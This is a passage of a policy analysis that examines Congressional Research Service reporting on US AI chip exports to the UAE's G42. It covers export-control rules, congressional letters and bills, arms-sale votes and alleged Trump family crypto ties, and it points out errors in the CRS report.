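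Below the threshold, this rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in Abu Dhabi. Above it, much depends on what the exporter and the data center know. A customer that hides its Chinese parent behind a company registered elsewhere could still gain access, so the quality of G42's customer checks matters more than before. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legal status of earlier deals that gave Chinese companies remote access, though its own published opinions had seemed to allow those deals.

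### War damage to data centers

The UAE's data centers had also become military targets by the time BIS issued either of the 2026 rules. According to the September 2026 CRS version, Iran damaged an Amazon Web Services facility in Abu Dhabi earlier in the year, and Amazon had to move its operations elsewhere until it could finish repairs. The report identifies "that same facility" as Stargate UAE and says it was also supposed to house servers for OpenAI, which has yet to sign a lease, perhaps because of the war.

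This almost certainly confuses two sites. Amazon opened its UAE data centers in 2022. Stargate UAE is the G42 project that OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. In late October 2026, EconoTimes still described it as planned, with the first 200 megawatts due to start operating before the end of the year. The CRS footnote cites a single *Wall Street Journal* article about Iranian drones and Gulf data centers, so CRS most likely merged two places the article discussed. The mistake could lead Congress to believe that Iran has already hit the flagship of the US-UAE partnership. The passage supports only an attack on an American company's existing cloud business and a delay in OpenAI's plans for a different site.

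CRS cites a September Reuters report that the UAE may spread its AI infrastructure over more sites and put some of it underground. This would make the chips harder to destroy, but it could also make them harder to inspect. The July rule does not help with inspection, because BIS left the address column for G42 and Core42 blank. CRS says that Microsoft is still investing in the UAE, citing a September news story about the company's plans to spend more than $10 billion in the Gulf. In October, EconoTimes reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was presenting AI services from the Abu Dhabi campus as a future Emirati export.

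## What the report gives Congress to act on

No version of the CRS report lists options for Congress on AI chips. The August 2024 text box, the AI sections of May 2025 and January 2026, and the scattered passages of September 2026 only describe what companies, governments and some members of Congress have done. CRS analysts can set out choices without favoring any of them, as one of Sharp's colleagues did in 2025 for chip exports to China, so CRS's neutrality doesn't explain the omission.

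Readers looking for ideas in Sharp's report therefore have to start from what members have already tried. On G42, members wrote letters and asked for meetings. They went further on arms sales to the UAE, where they introduced bills and the Senate held a vote, but the law they used does not cover chips.

### Requests about G42

The August 2024 and May 2025 versions of the report both record the House China committee's request that the Commerce Department examine G42 for the Entity List. Mike Gallagher, then the committee's chairman, made the request in a letter dated 3 January 2024. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, he linked G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that he accused of supporting China's military and human rights abuses. A committee chairman can't order a listing, and thirty months after the letter, the department's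 Bureau of Industry and Security put G42 on a list of approved chip buyers.

Both versions also say that "some lawmakers" had called for a further assessment of the risks of corporate partnerships with G42. Sharp's source is a *Wall Street Journal* story from 13 July 2024. Three days before it, the chairmen of two House committees, Michael McCaul (Foreign Affairs) and John Moolenaar (China), had written to President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), is much more specific than Sharp's summary. They understood that Microsoft would withhold sensitive technology from G42 in the first phase of the deal, and that talks on exporting it in a second phase had begun. They asked for:

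- a formal assessment by the National Intelligence Council of G42's ties to China's ruling party, military and state, and of the risk that US technology would reach China through the partnership
- the results of that assessment before any technology, services or research went to G42
- a briefing on the intelligence and the planned safeguards before officials approved the second phase
- a role for Congress in setting the conditions for sharing advanced AI technology with other countries

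McCaul and Moolenaar wanted the evidence from Sullivan while Congress could still influence the deal's terms, but they did not ask him to stop the deal. Sharp's summary leaves out that timing and the last request, the only one that would have given Congress a lasting say. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had been in regular dialogue with lawmakers and that Sullivan looked forward to continuing it, according to *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI*, a Reuters story reposted by Lincoln Daily News.

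The cancelled meetings date from the same month. Sharp cites Reuters as reporting that the UAE embassy called off meetings between congressional staff and G42 executives. He doesn't mention that Reuters got the account from an unnamed congressional spokesperson, who was not a neutral source. The spokesperson said in Reuters' *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and US congressional staffers* (2024) that the UAE ambassador had "personally intervened" to keep the China committee's staff from meeting G42 and Emirati officials. PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes a committee spokesperson as warning that Congress would now "get more involved in oversight of these negotiations".

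If it did, it did not stop the exports. The Biden Administration licensed chips for Microsoft's UAE data center that December. A few weeks later, Axios' *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025) reported that Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, still had serious concerns about the deal. But they also saw foreign demand for US technology as a chance to draw companies and countries away from Beijing. At that point, the committee's leaders in both parties seem to have wanted strict conditions more than a ban.

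### Arms sales, and why chips are different

The report is more useful on arms. Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the Stand Up for Sudan Act (S. 935 in the Senate). Van Hollen's office says in *Van Hollen, Jacobs Reintroduce Bill to Prohibit U.S. Arms Sales to UAE* that the bill would ban US arms sales to the UAE until the country stops giving material support to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies providing such support.

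The September 2026 version gives the House bill's number correctly as H.R. 2059 in the summary, but as H.R. 2509 in the body. Earlier versions and MoveOn's *Tell Congress*, a petition for the bill, also use H.R. 2059. LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, lists H.R. 2509 under other members, including Steven Horsford and August Pfluger. CRS evidently swapped two digits, and an aide who looked up the number given in the body would find the wrong bill.

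In May 2025, Van Hollen and four other senators filed resolutions to block three sales: $1.32 billion in Chinook helicopters, $130 million in support for F-16 fighters and $150 million in helicopter parts. On 11 June, the Senate voted 39 to 56 against taking S.J.Res. 54 out of the Foreign Relations Committee, so the resolution never came to a vote. According to the January 2026 version, the senators objected to the president's personal business dealings in the UAE. Those dealings are also central to the dispute over chips, but the only related Senate vote in the report was about an arms sale. In March 2026, Van Hollen proposed another resolution, S.J.Res. 158, against a $644 million sale of F-16 munitions and upgrades. The September version does not give its outcome.

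The Arms Export Control Act allowed senators to force the 2025 vote. It requires the administration to notify Congress of arms sales above set values, and Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution. This is a weak check because the president can veto the resolution. Committee leaders can also try to hold up a sale informally before the formal notice, but that depends on the administration's cooperation. The May 2025 version quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accusing the Trump Administration of deciding to "bypass the Congressional committee review process" for UAE arms.

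Chip exports get even less congressional review than arms sales. CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that chip export licenses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president authority over "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers the law through its own regulations, and Congress has no vote on individual licenses. So although Congress received formal notice of $130 million in F-16 support, it had no say over G42's license for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. It also didn't vote on the July 2026 rule that removed G42's need for a license. Congress would have to change the law to get a power over chip exports similar to the one it has over arms sales.

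### The choices CRS offers in another report

*U.S. Export Controls and China* (CRS report R48642, 2025) sets out steps Congress could take on chips in its "Issues for Congress" section. The first edition lists Karen M. Sutter, a specialist in Asian trade and finance, as the author. She wrote the steps with China in mind, but some would also affect the UAE.

| What Congress could do, according to R48642 | Relevance to the UAE |
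|---|---|
| Ban revenue sharing in return for licenses, or allow BIS to charge fees | Little. This responds to a deal that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds from certain chips sold to China |
| Write the BIS rules issued since 2022 into law | High. They include the 2023 requirement for licenses to ship advanced chips to the UAE |
| Study BIS's new annual report on licenses and end-use checks, and ensure that BIS hands over licensing decisions and export data | Some. Export data could show how many chips G42 receives, but licensing records will not while it needs no license |
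| Make BIS resume its public reports on trade with China, and have it report on China's progress in chips | None directly |
| Consider new controls on parts of the chip supply chain that remain open to China | High. Sutter counts "third-party computing" among them, which would include renting chips in Abu Dhabi. BIS restricted much of this in November 2026 |

Writing the rules into law would matter most for the UAE. BIS exempted G42 by regulation and can extend the exemption the same way when it expires in April 2027. If the license requirement were in statute, BIS could waive it only as far as Congress allowed. But Congress would have to choose which version of the rules to adopt, because the current one includes the exemption. Sharp's January 2026 AI section and the September 2026 passages on AI appeared after Sutter's report, but neither refers readers to it.

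Members can also demand information without a new law. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to require BIS to turn over information about AI chips reaching China, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Her party was in the minority, so she could not call a hearing herself. Two weeks later, she wrote to the Commerce Secretary requesting answers about the UAE, but did not invoke that power.

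### Bills on tracking and review

Sutter also lists bills on chip exports, including one on chip security and a defense-bill amendment that would give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. Warren describes three bills, two of which share those aims, in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), issued the day BIS announced the July rule.

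The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705) would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for advanced chips, such as a way to check a chip's location. Location checks could catch a shipment from Abu Dhabi to China, but they would not detect a Chinese customer renting the same chips over the internet. The case for tracking grew stronger in December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers were smuggled" to China with his company's chips in them. *Jensen Huang tells US Senate 'computers were smuggled' to China* (Combs, 2026) reports that Huang was walking back earlier denials.

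The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final act. By then, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks had introduced it as a separate bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, also from Warren and Banks, comes closest to the arms-sales model. It would let Congress review and block licenses for advanced chips going to China and a few other adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version in January 2026. The UAE is not one of the named adversaries, so the bill would not give Congress a vote on chips for G42.

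Warren calls the UAE a country of concern in discussing the Chip Security and GAIN AI bills. GAIN AI may still not cover the UAE, depending on how the bill defines that term. If the definition relies on BIS's country groups, the bill may no longer cover the UAE, because the July rule moved the country into a favored group. Warren's July statement does not present any of the three bills as law, and no sign has turned up that Congress had enacted any of them by early December 2026.

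### The Trump family's business ties

Krishnamoorthi objected on security grounds. In May 2025 he warned that China could obtain chips sent to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). When the Commerce Department licensed sales to G42 and a Saudi company that November, he called it "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded an immediate briefing. In a statement published by the China committee's Democrats (2025), he also said the government had acted "without guardrails". This was too strong, since the licenses came with security and reporting conditions, but the department did not publish them, so he had little way to judge.

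Warren also objects to Emirati financial ties to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump's sons helped found in 2024. In January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had bought 49% of the company days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm whose license applications BIS has promised to view favorably, is also linked to World Liberty. ChinaTechNews reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's digital dollar, which brought the new currency a lot of business.

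Warren says Trump personally made $263 million in connection with Tahnoon's purchase. A letter from House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cites a press estimate that the Trump family received $187 million from the sale.

The most useful part of Warren's August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), concerns export controls rather than crypto. She points out that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls. Citing Politico, she adds that the administration overruled career staff who had warned that the technology could be diverted to China. In one of her seven questions, she asks for any analysis of whether China's military or intelligence agencies could gain access to G42's chips, and an answer would be valuable even if the crypto deals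 had no influence.

Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote to Lutnick two weeks after Warren. In the letter, published by Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), they asked whether the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had approved the UAE's new status, and requested the text of any export-control agreements with the UAE. They wrongly said that the UAE's old export groups carried US arms embargoes, even though the country buys billions of dollars in American weapons. They set a deadline of 2 September, but no public reply to either letter has turned up.

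According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the administration still publicly justifies the rule by citing the alliance, trade and the UAE's commitment to export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer when she asked whether Lutnick had. He also declined to tell another member whether he had discussed the restrictions with Steve Witkoff, a Trump envoy with ties to World Liberty.

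The public record does not show that the payments influenced the rule. ChinaTechNews notes that the rule contains no evidence of this, though a regulation would be unlikely to state such a motive. The sequence of events is suspicious, but the war is a plausible alternative explanation. One of the articles Warren cites, from the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the chips in its headline as a reward for backing the American war effort. Kessler's refusals to answer don't prove that the payments had an influence, but they are a good reason for Congress to press for the documents.

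The CRS report covers very little of this dispute. The January 2026 version cites a September 2025 *New York Times* investigation into two deals, one that gave the UAE chips and one that brought Trump's circle a fortune in crypto. But the citation is only in a footnote, supporting a sentence that says the administration deliberated over chip policy before and after Trump's visit. The AI section does not discuss the subject of the investigation. Sharp could not have included Tahnoon's stake, which became public 11 days after that version's date. CRS had eight months to add it before the September 2026 version, which describes the July rule but does not mention World Liberty, the reported staff warnings or the letters to Lutnick. CRS could have covered the allegations and the administration's reply without taking sides, as it does in the same version with the UAE's alleged support for the Rapid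 Support Forces.
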